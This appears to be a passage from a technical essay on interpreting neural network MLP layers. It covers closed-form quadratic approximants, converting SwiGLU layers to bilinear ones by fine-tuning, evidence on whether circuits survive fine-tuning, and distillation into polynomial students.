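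Swish has no such formula, but a numerical integral over one variable gives the value to high precision.

### The best quadratic fit

To fit a quadratic, Belrose and Rigg treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an extra input variable. A quadratic function of x is linear in this longer list of inputs, so least squares applies again. The fit now requires averages such as E[σ(z)xᵢxⱼ], which are integrals over three correlated variables. Their "master theorem" reduces these to integrals over z alone.

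The proof begins with a regression. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two variables that are jointly Gaussian with z, and split each into a part that z predicts and a remainder:

Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢz + εᵢ, with βᵢ = Cov(Yᵢ, z)/Var(z) and αᵢ = E[Yᵢ] − βᵢE[z]

For Gaussian variables the remainders are fully independent of z, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with it. Now multiply out Y₁Y₂ and average each term. Those with a single ε vanish because ε has mean zero, and the term with both contributes their covariance:

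E[σ(z)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂E[σ(z)z²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[σ(z)z] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[σ(z)]

Here Cov(ε₁, ε₂) = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) − Cov(Y₁, z)Cov(Y₂, z)/Var(z). For n variables, the same expansion gives a weighted sum of the averages E[σ(z)zᵏ] for k from 0 to n.

The paper's printed formulas contain some slips, though none undermines the approach. The paper multiplies α₁α₂ by Cov(ε₁, ε₂) where it should add them, and it wrongly ends the general sum at n − 1. Its application of Stein's lemma also leaves out the product of the two means, E[σ(zₕ)]E[xⱼ], which matters whenever an input has a nonzero mean.

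The same regression has a much simpler solution, because unit h's best quadratic in x depends on x only through zₕ. Let pₕ(zₕ) be the unit's best quadratic in zₕ alone. By the definition of least squares, its error has zero average product with 1, zₕ and zₕ². Averaging any product xᵢxⱼ over the inputs that share one value of zₕ gives a quadratic in zₕ, since xᵢ and xⱼ are each linear in zₕ plus noise independent of zₕ. The error therefore has zero average product with xᵢxⱼ as well, and no other quadratic in x can reduce it.

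Least-squares fits also add: the best fit to a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their best fits. So, for a single Gaussian, the best quadratic for the layer is the sum of the units' own best quadratics, and the interaction matrix for output k is

Qₖ = Σₕ Dₖₕ · ½E[σ″(zₕ)] · uₕuₕᵀ

Fitting one unit at a time is then optimal after all, provided that the analyst fits each unit to the mean and variance it actually receives. The unit's full quadratic is

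pₕ(z) = E[σ(zₕ)] + E[σ′(zₕ)](z − mₕ) + ½E[σ″(zₕ)]((z − mₕ)² − sₕ²)

This resembles a Taylor expansion with the derivatives averaged over the input distribution. Morala and colleagues instead take the derivatives at zero. For ReLU, the average second derivative is the density of zₕ at the kink, φ(mₕ/sₕ)/sₕ.

A layer that returns the larger of two inputs makes a convenient check. It needs three ReLU units:

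max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians. The units ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) have the same uuᵀ and opposite output weights, so they cancel in Q. For the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u is (1, −1) and s is √2, which makes ½E[σ″] equal to 0.399/(2√2), or about 0.141. The interaction matrix is therefore

Q = 0.141 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

Every unit is on half of the time, so the linear part is ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½x₂ + ½x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂). With the constant, the approximant is

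0.282 + ½(x₁ + x₂) + 0.141(x₁ − x₂)²

This polynomial is the average of the two inputs plus an amount that grows with the square of their difference. It explains 96.7% of the variance, the same share as for a single ReLU. When both inputs are 1, it gives 1.28.

In general, the explained variance of individual units doesn't determine the explained variance of a layer. Consider two layers that contain the same two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and differ only in the sign of one output weight. The first computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so a straight line fits it perfectly. The second computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and for a standard Gaussian x the best quadratic explains only 87.6% of its variance.

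### What the interaction matrix keeps of the individual units

The formula for Qₖ comes from a family of identities that predates its use in interpretability. *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning* (2014) extends Stein's lemma to derivatives of any order, with Hermite polynomials as the special case for Gaussian inputs. The matrix of the best quadratic is therefore half the function's average matrix of second derivatives, for any function. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) uses the fourth-order version to learn a network's weights from examples of its inputs and outputs. In that version, each unit contributes the tensor product of four copies of its weight vector.

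A higher-order polynomial may suit that purpose better. The eigenvectors of Qₖ are perpendicular and the units' weight vectors usually are not, so an eigenvector is typically a blend of several units. A matrix alone does not contain enough information to separate them. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) explains that a matrix can be split into a sum of simple terms in many ways, but an array with three or more indices usually has only one such split, under mild conditions.

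The interaction matrices for all the outputs can be stacked into a three-index array. In principle this array determines the units' weight directions, which no single matrix does, although finding the decomposition is NP-hard in general. An analyst who has the weights already knows these directions. But the eigenvectors of one output's matrix may be directions that the layer as a whole does not keep separate.

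### Gated layers

In a GLU, each hidden unit computes vₕσ(zₕ), where vₕ = uₕ·x and zₕ = gₕ·x, with a bias added to either if the layer has one. The two are jointly Gaussian, so Belrose and Rigg can apply the master theorem with vₕ as one of the extra variables. Averaging second derivatives gets to the interaction matrix faster:

Qₖ = ½ Σₕ Dₖₕ ( E[σ′(zₕ)](uₕgₕᵀ + gₕuₕᵀ) + E[vₕσ″(zₕ)] gₕgₕᵀ )

The term with uₕgₕᵀ + gₕuₕᵀ is the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, with each unit scaled by the gate's average slope. The remaining term is a correction that vanishes when vₕ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with zₕ. If the gate's input zₕ also has mean zero, the gate's average slope is exactly ½ for ReLU, GELU and Swish. The quadratic part of the best approximant is then half that of the bilinear layer obtained by deleting the activation function and keeping the weights.

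Gated units lose more in the conversion than ungated ones because the gate's activation function has to be replaced with a straight line to keep the layer at degree two. When vₕ and zₕ are independent standard Gaussians, the best quadratic explains about 82% of the variance of the unit's output, whether the gate uses ReLU or Swish. Most current language models use SwiGLU, so 82% is a better initial estimate for them than the 96.7% for an ungated ReLU, though the fit to real gates may be better or worse.

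### Inputs that form clusters

Many datasets are better described by several Gaussians than by one, for instance one for each digit in a set of handwritten digits. Belrose and Rigg extend their method to these Gaussian mixtures using the law of total covariance, under which the overall covariance is the average covariance within the clusters plus the covariance between the cluster means. Stein's lemma gives the part within each cluster, so the linear fit is still exact and takes little compute.

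The quadratic fit is much harder because the unit-by-unit formula no longer holds. That formula requires the rest of x to be linear in zₕ plus independent noise. In a mixture, zₕ also gives information about which cluster the input came from, and the rest of x depends on the cluster.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs form two equally common clusters. In one, x₁ averages 3 and x₂ is very close to 1. In the other, x₁ averages −3 and x₂ is very close to −1. Within each cluster, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1. A unit that computes ReLU(x₁) ignores x₂, but its output is almost exactly ½x₁ + ½x₁x₂, except on the roughly one input in 700 where x₁ has the wrong sign for its cluster. The best quadratic is therefore close to that formula, and it contains an interaction between x₁ and x₂ that is absent from the unit's weights.

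The same can happen with any fit to real data. The approximant predicts the unit well, but part of its interaction matrix describes how the inputs vary together. An analyst could easily mistake this part for something the network computes, a confusion the Gaussian assumption was meant to prevent. Comparing the mixture fit with a single-Gaussian fit of the same layer would at least show which interactions depend on the choice of input distribution.

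Without the unit-by-unit formula, the analyst has to solve the full least-squares problem. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. The covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries, too many to fit in the memory of an H100, a high-end graphics card. The arithmetic needed to solve the system grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so a layer as wide as those of Llama 3 8B would need about 20,000 times as much as MNIST.

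Belrose and Rigg's quadratic results for MNIST come only partly from the closed form. They first compute the quadratic for standard Gaussian inputs, which is easy because the covariance matrix is diagonal. They then adjust its coefficients by stochastic gradient descent on random samples from the mixture. The squared error has no false minima, so the result should be close to the true best fit.

Belrose and Rigg also warn that a degree-n polynomial for an MLP with k inputs and d outputs has about dkⁿ coefficients, so they regard degree two as the practical limit. When the input distribution is a single Gaussian, this limit applies only to writing out every coefficient. An analyst can instead store one short polynomial for each hidden unit, and going from degree two to degree four then adds just two numbers per unit. The higher-degree polynomial may be useful for measuring how much a quadratic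 misses, but no eigendecomposition will make it readable.

### The MNIST experiments

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units. This network is a single MLP layer, so the approximants cover the whole computation from pixels to the ten digit scores. They chose MNIST because a Gaussian mixture approximates it unusually well, and people have difficulty telling the mixture's samples from real digits. Their mixture had one component per digit, with the mean and covariance of that digit's images.

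At the end of training, the quadratic approximant explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. This figure comes from samples of the mixture used for fitting, not from real images. The network is therefore nearly quadratic on inputs that resemble MNIST in their means and covariances. The approximant may explain less of the variance on real digits, though the resemblance makes a large gap unlikely.

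Belrose and Rigg also fitted linear and quadratic approximants to checkpoints saved throughout training. The linear fit began to worsen sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use pairs of pixels after first relying on single ones, consistent with the idea that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. Both fits improved during the first few hundred steps, which they did not expect. That improvement disappeared when they compared the predicted probabilities of the digits instead of the raw outputs, so it may have little to do with what the network had learned.

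In a longer training run, plots of the linear coefficients for the digit 3 and of the leading eigenvector of its quadratic were easiest to recognise as a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the network began to overfit and the plots became less clear.

The most useful experiment for an analyst tests whether a finding about the approximant also holds for the original network. The approximant's linear coefficients form a 784 × 10 matrix, which singular value decomposition breaks into ten directions in pixel space, ranked by how strongly they affect the outputs. Belrose and Rigg removed these directions from every test image, strongest first, and ran the altered images through the original ReLU network. Its accuracy fell below 50% with four directions removed and close to chance with all ten removed, although a person could still read the digits. The approximants' accuracy fell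 at almost the same rate.

The collapse is expected for at least the linear approximant, because once all ten directions are removed, a linear function with those coefficients gives the same output for every image. The original network also failed, even though the other 774 input dimensions remained. This is an early test of mechanistic faithfulness at the level of the input, since the same intervention had nearly the same effect on the approximant and the network.

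Belrose and Rigg do not compare their attack with one that uses ten directions taken from the data, such as the differences between the average images of the digits, and I would still want that comparison. Those directions might do as much damage. In that case the attack would show that MNIST classifiers depend on a few obvious directions, which is true but is weaker evidence about the closed-form fit. The attack also uses only the linear coefficients, so it is not evidence that removing a leading eigenvector of the quadratic would affect the original network as the approximant predicts.

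### Prospects for language models

Belrose and Rigg suggest applying the method to the MLP layers of transformers. Decomposing the interaction matrix of every output would give up to 589,824 directions for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. An analyst could try to interpret a direction by checking which next words it makes more likely. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the closed-form fit on a transformer.

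One obstacle is that a transformer's activations are only roughly Gaussian. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* shows histograms from GPT2-medium that look Gaussian in both the first block and layer 10. More detailed analyses find heavier tails, closer to a logistic distribution, and small secondary peaks. Heavy tails alone worsen the fit only slightly. If a ReLU's input follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the quadratic fitted for a Gaussian still explains about 94% of the variance, compared with 96.7% for a Gaussian input. The secondary peaks are more concerning because they suggest clusters. Histograms of individual activations also can't show whether the activations are jointly Gaussian, as the unit-by-unit formula requires.

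Several experiments have fitted simple functions to transformer layers from recorded activations, which gives some idea of what to expect from a polynomial. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted the best linear map to one MLP layer at a time, using 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then replaced the layer with it. The paper reports the resulting harm as the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

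| Model | Parameters | Smallest rise for any layer tested | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out the first layer, where Balogh describes the increase in perplexity as catastrophic. Elsewhere in the GPT-2 models, replacing a layer raises perplexity surprisingly little, but perplexity can stay low even when the replacement fits poorly. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so it can often do without any one layer. In GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that deleting the last MLP layer raises perplexity by only 16.9%. A small increase after replacement may therefore mean that the layer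 is nearly linear or that it doesn't matter much, and explained variance would help to distinguish the two.

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) trains both linear and quadratic maps on recorded activations from GPT-2, Pythia-160m and a small Llama-style model with SwiGLU layers. It keeps the quadratic part small by limiting its rank to 16. It concludes that how well a linear map can replace a layer depends on what the layer has learned, not on its architecture. If so, an analyst should measure the fit for each layer, because a result from one may not hold for the next.

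Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, reports the most discouraging result for quadratics. Balogh subtracted the best linear fit from the output of each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, then fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the remainder. On the tenth of tokens where the linear fit did worst, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance at layer 9 and 26% at layer 11. Sorting the tokens into clusters and fitting each one separately did not help. Balogh attributes this to units that behave like switches. One unit in layer 11 is on for just 11% of tokens, and almost never at the same time as seven others that are usually on. This arrangement did not clearly reappear in the two larger GPT-2 models.

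These percentages are not comparable with the 95% for MNIST because they leave out everything a linear map explains and count only the hardest tokens. The fits also used only the 50 combinations of the layer's 768 inputs that vary most, and the layer may well respond to others. Lack of data could account for some of the failure at higher degrees. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,425 coefficients besides the constant, but Balogh had only 7,000 tokens to fit it (a tenth of the 100,000, less the 30% held out for testing). The closed-form fit takes its coefficients from the weights and can use all 768 inputs without overfitting. Running it on the same layers and scoring it on the same tokens would help show whether the quadratics failed because of the network or because of the way Balogh fitted them.

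## Fine-tuning a gated MLP into a bilinear one

A closed-form fit leaves some error in every layer it replaces, and the rest of the network is not adjusted to compensate. An analyst with modest computing resources can instead remove the activation functions and retrain the weights to compensate for the change. Pearce and colleagues propose a way to do this for SwiGLU models in an appendix titled "Your transformer is secretly bilinear".

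### Lowering β to zero

Swish belongs to a family of functions with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

SwiGLU models normally use β = 1. A β of about 1.7 closely approximates GELU, so the method also suits models with GELU gates, such as Google's Gemma. As *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out, a large β gives a function close to ReLU, and β = 0 gives exactly z/2, because sigmoid(0) is ½. Setting β to zero therefore turns a SwiGLU layer into

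D((Ux) ⊙ ½(Gx)) = ½ Bilinear(x)

The factor of one half is harmless, since the analyst can absorb it into D.

An exact identity shows what happens at values of β in between:

Swish_β(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(βz/2)

The first term does not contain β. Every SwiGLU layer is therefore half of the bilinear layer with the same weights, plus a remainder, and lowering β shrinks only the remainder. When βz is small, the remainder has a simple expansion:

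Swish_β(z) = z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + …

The layer's other branch multiplies each of these terms by u·x. The term z/2 then gives the quadratic part of the layer, βz²/4 the cubic part, and β³z⁴/48 a part of degree five. So midway through the conversion the layer is not bilinear, and an interaction matrix computed from its weights leaves out the cubic part. The cubic part is βz/2 times the size of the quadratic part. At β = 0.1, this is 5% for a unit with z = 1 and 50% for a unit with z = 10.

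The expansion converges only when |βz| < π, so units with large gate inputs need the exact formula. At z = 20, about three quarters of the remainder is still present when β has fallen to 0.1. If β falls at a constant rate, such a unit changes mostly in the last tenth of the schedule. Lowering β more slowly near zero might disrupt the network less, but nobody appears to have tried it.

β also has to reach zero exactly. Swish_β(z) equals Swish₁(βz)/β, so a layer with β = 0.1 is just an ordinary SwiGLU layer with gate weights ten times smaller and output weights ten times larger. In principle, training could cancel a reduction in β by enlarging the gate weights again. At β = 0 it can't.

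The half-strength bilinear layer that remains at β = 0 is also the quadratic part of Belrose and Rigg's best approximant when the gate inputs average zero and are uncorrelated with the other branch. Their approximant also has a linear part, which a bilinear layer without biases cannot represent. If the two branches are independent standard Gaussians, the half-strength layer alone explains about 70% of the variance of a unit's output, compared with 82% when the linear part is included. Llama-style MLP layers have no biases, but adding one of about 0.41 to the gate branch would supply the missing linear part for such a unit before any retraining. This improvement would take little compute and also seems to be untested.

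### The TinyLlama experiment

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on TinyLlama-1.1B, a 22-layer SwiGLU model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned it on 400 million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using a single A40 GPU. They lowered β linearly to zero over the first 120 million tokens, then trained the resulting bilinear model on the remaining 280 million. They trained a control model the same way but left β unchanged.

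When fine-tuning ended, the bilinear model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, and the gap was still closing. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a difference of 0.05 means roughly 5% higher perplexity. The conversion takes little compute, since the fine-tuning used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the pretraining.

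Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the same work, give more detail on a similar experiment:

| Version of TinyLlama | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss on FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

Both bilinear versions had a lower loss than the original model because TinyLlama's pretraining data differed from FineWeb, so any fine-tuning on FineWeb lowers the loss there. Comparing them with the control isolates the effect of removing the activation function. After 105 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the control's, which is about 17% higher perplexity. After 500 million tokens the gap was down to 0.06, although the control had stopped at 105 million. The control's loss had levelled off by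 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model's was still falling.

The later experiment used only one schedule for β because computing power was limited, but in the earlier one Pearce and colleagues compared two. One run set β to zero immediately, and the other lowered it linearly over all 105 million tokens. Both ended with the same loss, which suggests that an analyst who cares only about loss can skip the gradual schedule. This is surprising if the schedule is meant to avoid disrupting the network. The result doesn't show which run stayed closer to the original model's way of computing, since two models can reach the same loss with different weights.

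The loss compares each model with the text, not with the original model, so it measures behavioural faithfulness only indirectly. The bilinear model might agree with the control on most tokens and differ badly on a few, or differ slightly everywhere. The earlier experiment did not test passages longer than 512 tokens, a quarter of the model's context length. Neither experiment compared a circuit before and after conversion. Pearce and colleagues warn that fine-tuning "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict", so they would prefer people to use the bilinear version as well as study it.

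A developer could do that, but an auditor has to report on the model already in use. The converted TinyLlama as a whole is also still not a polynomial, because its attention and normalisation layers are unchanged.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment or a conversion of a larger model. Few people work in the area. An August 2026 survey by Tarasov and colleagues counts only three substantive works that use tensor methods for interpretability. It is not yet known whether much larger models can be converted with as little fine-tuning as TinyLlama.

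### How much of the gap comes from the bilinear form

Part of the 0.05 gap could be inherent to bilinear layers, so that further training would not remove it. Models trained from scratch give an idea of how large that part is. The table shows their losses with bilinear, SwiGLU and ReGLU layers (ReGLU is a GLU with ReLU as the activation function).

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
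| Shazeer, filling gaps in text, equal training steps | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, children's stories, equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, children's stories, equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Shazeer's 2020 comparison used an encoder-decoder model, an older design in which one network processes the text and another generates the answer. All the versions had the same number of parameters. An ungated ReLU layer did clearly worse than any of them, at 1.677. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the bilinear model scored about half a point below SwiGLU on the GLUE benchmark and slightly above it on a question-answering test.

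Pearce and colleagues used a 6-layer model with about 30 million parameters. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but each training step took longer, so the advantage almost disappeared when both trained for the same amount of time. The 500-million-parameter models mentioned earlier were also nearly equal.

In the two comparisons with equal training steps or data, the bilinear layer raises the loss by 0.012 to 0.016, which increases perplexity by between 1% and 2%. The gap after converting TinyLlama is three to four times as large. The models and texts are too different for an exact comparison, but most of TinyLlama's gap probably comes from the conversion rather than from a limit on what bilinear layers can learn. If so, longer fine-tuning should close much of the gap, as Pearce and colleagues expect.

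The near-parity of bilinear layers at 500 million parameters might not hold in larger models, though. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, another activation function, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The difference in training loss grew with the amount of computation and reached 1%. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for bilinear layers.

### Why a trained gate is harder to remove

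Unlike a model trained with bilinear layers from the start, a SwiGLU model may have learned over trillions of tokens to rely on its gate. Swish outputs 4.97 at z = 5 and −0.03 at z = −5, so the gate either passes on the signal from the other branch or blocks it. With β = 0 the outputs are 2.5 and −2.5, so the signal passes at equal strength in both cases, with its sign reversed in the second. If a unit's gate was shut for most tokens, the conversion adds an unwanted contribution for each of those tokens, and the other weights have to change to compensate.

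The blogger guydar, in *brain dump on parameter decompositions*, sees the gates as useful to the analyst. In this view, a SwiGLU layer is the bilinear layer with the same weights, plus gates that set how much each hidden unit contributes on a given input. The gates make individual hidden units natural parts to study. Removing them gives the analyst exact interaction matrices but takes away a clue about which units work together on a particular token.

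Long training may make the gate more important. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens using 8-bit numbers, which cover a narrow range of values. Late in training, the runs became unstable because SwiGLU layers produced extremely large outputs. They link the large outputs to a unit's two weight vectors, u and g, gradually coming to point along the same line.

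Suppose u and g have become identical. The unit then computes z · Swish(z) = z² · sigmoid(z), which is almost exactly 100 at z = 10 and about 0.005 at z = −10. After conversion it computes z²/2, which is 50 in both cases. The original unit responded strongly to one direction and almost not at all to its opposite, but the converted unit responds equally to both. Retraining could repair this by moving u and g apart again, or by using other units to cancel the unwanted response at negative z.

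It is unknown whether TinyLlama's weights are aligned this way. The effect appeared only in prolonged training, so converting a briefly trained model could easily make production models seem easier to convert than they are.

Researchers have more experience replacing Swish with ReLU. They do this for speed, because ReLU outputs many exact zeros and a computer can skip the corresponding multiplications. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) made the change in pretrained Llama models and found that performance recovered very quickly with fine-tuning. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues switched from Swish to ReLU for the last 5% to 10% of training in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The loss jumped at the switch, then recovered rapidly.

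Lomeli and colleagues attribute the recovery to the similarity of the two functions. Both approach 0 for very negative inputs and z for very positive ones, and they agree at zero. The function z/2 agrees with Swish only at zero, so these successes provide little evidence about how easily a network can do without its gate altogether.

One of their results is more encouraging for bilinear conversion. The best 3-billion-parameter model that ended its training with ReLU reached a validation loss of 1.992, compared with 2.043 for a model that used ReLU throughout and 1.974 for one that used Swish throughout. For most of the first model's training, its activation function alternated at random between Swish and ReLU on negative inputs, which prepared it for the switch to ReLU. Starting with an activation function that trains well and changing it later can therefore work better than using the final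 one from the start. If the same is true of bilinear layers, a converted model could eventually outperform one trained as bilinear from scratch, but that would require a much longer experiment than TinyLlama's.

Any such experiment should report benchmark scores as well as loss, since changing the gate can affect some abilities more than others. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) compares LLaMA models with SwiGLU layers to versions with ReGLU layers. The ReGLU versions score lower on average, by 3.1 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.8 at 13 billion and 6.1 at 70 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 54% with SwiGLU and 36% with ReGLU, but at 13 billion the ReGLU version scores higher. Pearce and colleagues report only the loss for TinyLlama.

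### Gates that are nearly bilinear

An analyst might accept a gate that is only approximately linear if it made the conversion easier. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose one called Signed Quadratic Shrink, or SQS. In the form they use, it is

SQS(z) = (z − c · sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5

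For small inputs this is close to z, apart from a tiny jump at zero. For larger inputs the denominator shrinks the output, giving 0.66 at z = 1 and 1.33 at z = 4, and the absolute value never exceeds 2. This is meant to limit the very large values and gradients that come from multiplying two linear branches.

Abohwo and Mosen trained one-layer classifiers with SQS gates on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then computed eigenvectors from the weights as they would for a bilinear layer. The eigenvectors were recognisable and resembled those of a separately trained bilinear model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 for the most important ones and at least 0.5 for the rest. In two-layer classifiers, SQS learned faster than a bilinear layer. Its final accuracy on clothing was 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for the bilinear version and 86.8% for SwiGLU. On digits, all three were within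 a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

The language results are much less informative. Abohwo and Mosen trained 4-layer models of width 128 on children's stories, and the final losses for five kinds of gate ranged from 1.902 for SQS to 1.907 for bilinear. The ReLU gate was within 0.0001 of SQS. Differences this small can't be interpreted without repeated runs, and the sample stories from every model are barely coherent.

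SQS still helps to separate Swish's blocking of negative inputs from its effect on large values. SQS treats negative inputs the same way as positive ones, with the sign reversed, so it doesn't block them. SQS layers learn about as well as SwiGLU layers on these small tasks, so a network can evidently learn them without a gate that blocks negative inputs. The bilinear layer's slower learning on the image tasks may have more to do with large values than with the lack of such a gate.

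All of this evidence comes from models trained from scratch, and nobody appears to have converted a pretrained model to SQS. A network that depends on shut gates would lose them with SQS, just as it does at β = 0. The analysis would also no longer be exact, because xᵀQx would not equal the layer's output. Abohwo and Mosen show that the eigenvectors resemble those of another model, but they do not measure how much of the SQS layer's output the eigenvectors account for. That share could be low for units with large inputs, where SQS is far from linear.

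### Does fine-tuning keep existing circuits?

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. If fine-tuning mostly preserves circuits, a finding about a converted model is likely to hold for the original. Several studies have compared circuits before and after fine-tuning, though none changed the activation function.

The most reassuring study is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024). They gave Llama-7B short descriptions of objects in labelled boxes and asked which object a given box contained. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads, in four groups, that matched the full model's accuracy of 66% when they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations,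 the circuit recovered 97% of the full model's accuracy. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, it recovered 89% and 88%, while random sets of 72 heads recovered almost nothing.

The heads also kept their roles. In both the original and fine-tuned models, the circuit passes along the position of the correct object in the text. The arithmetic models did better at the task, with 82% accuracy, and fine-tuning had enlarged their circuits to 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

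However, Prakash and colleagues studied only the attention heads and left every MLP layer in place. Their result makes it plausible that the routing of information between tokens would survive a bilinear conversion, but it offers no evidence about the computation inside the MLP layers, which the conversion changes.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, looked at both kinds of layer and found more change. They chose arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning, because earlier studies had mostly used tasks the models could already do. The circuits' components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much. New connections appeared mainly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

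Some of that difference is expected, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. Connections will therefore tend to change more than components even when the reorganisation is slight. The task also matters, because fine-tuning that teaches a model something new has to build new mechanisms. A bilinear conversion trains the model to keep doing what it already does, and in that respect it is closer to the case that Prakash and colleagues studied.

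*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it, and compares the highest-ranked 5% of connections in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models. The two versions share 64% to 66% of these connections, while the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model share 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the ranking little more than changing the anchor did. The within-model overlap is a useful baseline because, without it, the effect of instruction tuning would have looked much larger.

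The control model provides a similar baseline for bilinear conversion. It has the same extra training but keeps its gates, so it would show how much a circuit changes from fine-tuning alone. Any further change in the bilinear model would be due to the loss of the gates. I expect this further change to be substantial in the MLP layers, since all 22 lose their gates, but that is a guess until someone runs the comparison.

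Comparing weights can give part of the answer without any circuit analysis. Setting β to zero in the original model, with no retraining, gives a bilinear version of each gated layer. An analyst can compare the interaction matrices of these layers with those of the retrained model, layer by layer, using a weight-based measure such as the one Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed for bilinear networks. If the two sets of matrices are close, most of the structure the analyst finds in the retrained layers was already in the original's weights, although this comparison ignores the original's gates. If they are far apart, retraining produced much of that structure.

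## Distilling a network into a polynomial student

The fine-tuned TinyLlama learned from web text, and its training did not reward agreement with the original model. Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce what the original network, the teacher, computes. Engineers usually distil a large model into a smaller one to save computing power. An analyst would instead choose a student with polynomial layers, which can be as large as the teacher.

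### Choosing what the student matches

The usual target is the teacher's final probabilities. Let zₜ and zₛ be the teacher's and student's logits on the same input, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the standard loss as a weighted sum of two terms:

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_KD

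L_label = −log softmax(zₛ)_y

L_KD = −τ² Σⱼ softmax(zₜ/τ)ⱼ log softmax(zₛ/τ)ⱼ

Here y is the correct answer and α sets how much weight it gets in the loss. An analyst who cares about the teacher and not the task would set α to zero. A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so the student also learns from the small probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. At very high temperatures, the loss roughly measures the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits.

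The small probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes carry a lot of information. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained 100-class image classifiers on a tenth of the teacher's data. The classifiers reached 35% accuracy with ordinary labels and 61% with the teacher's outputs. Softening the labels evenly across the wrong classes added only 0.4 points, so the gain came from the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. This is encouraging for an auditor who has the model but little data.

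Matching outputs puts no direct constraint on the steps in between. A common remedy is to match hidden states as well, meaning the vectors that pass from layer to layer. *EncFormer* (2026), a system for running encrypted transformers, uses a loss with all three parts:

L = λ₁ L_label + λ₂ L_KD + λ₃ Σ_ℓ ‖hₛ^ℓ − hₜ^ℓ‖²

where h^ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and the λs are weights. (It writes L_KD in a slightly different form, which has the same gradient for the student.)

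An analyst can also train each polynomial layer separately. This means running the teacher, recording the input x and output f(x) of an MLP layer, and fitting a polynomial p to minimise

L = E‖p(x) − f(x)‖²

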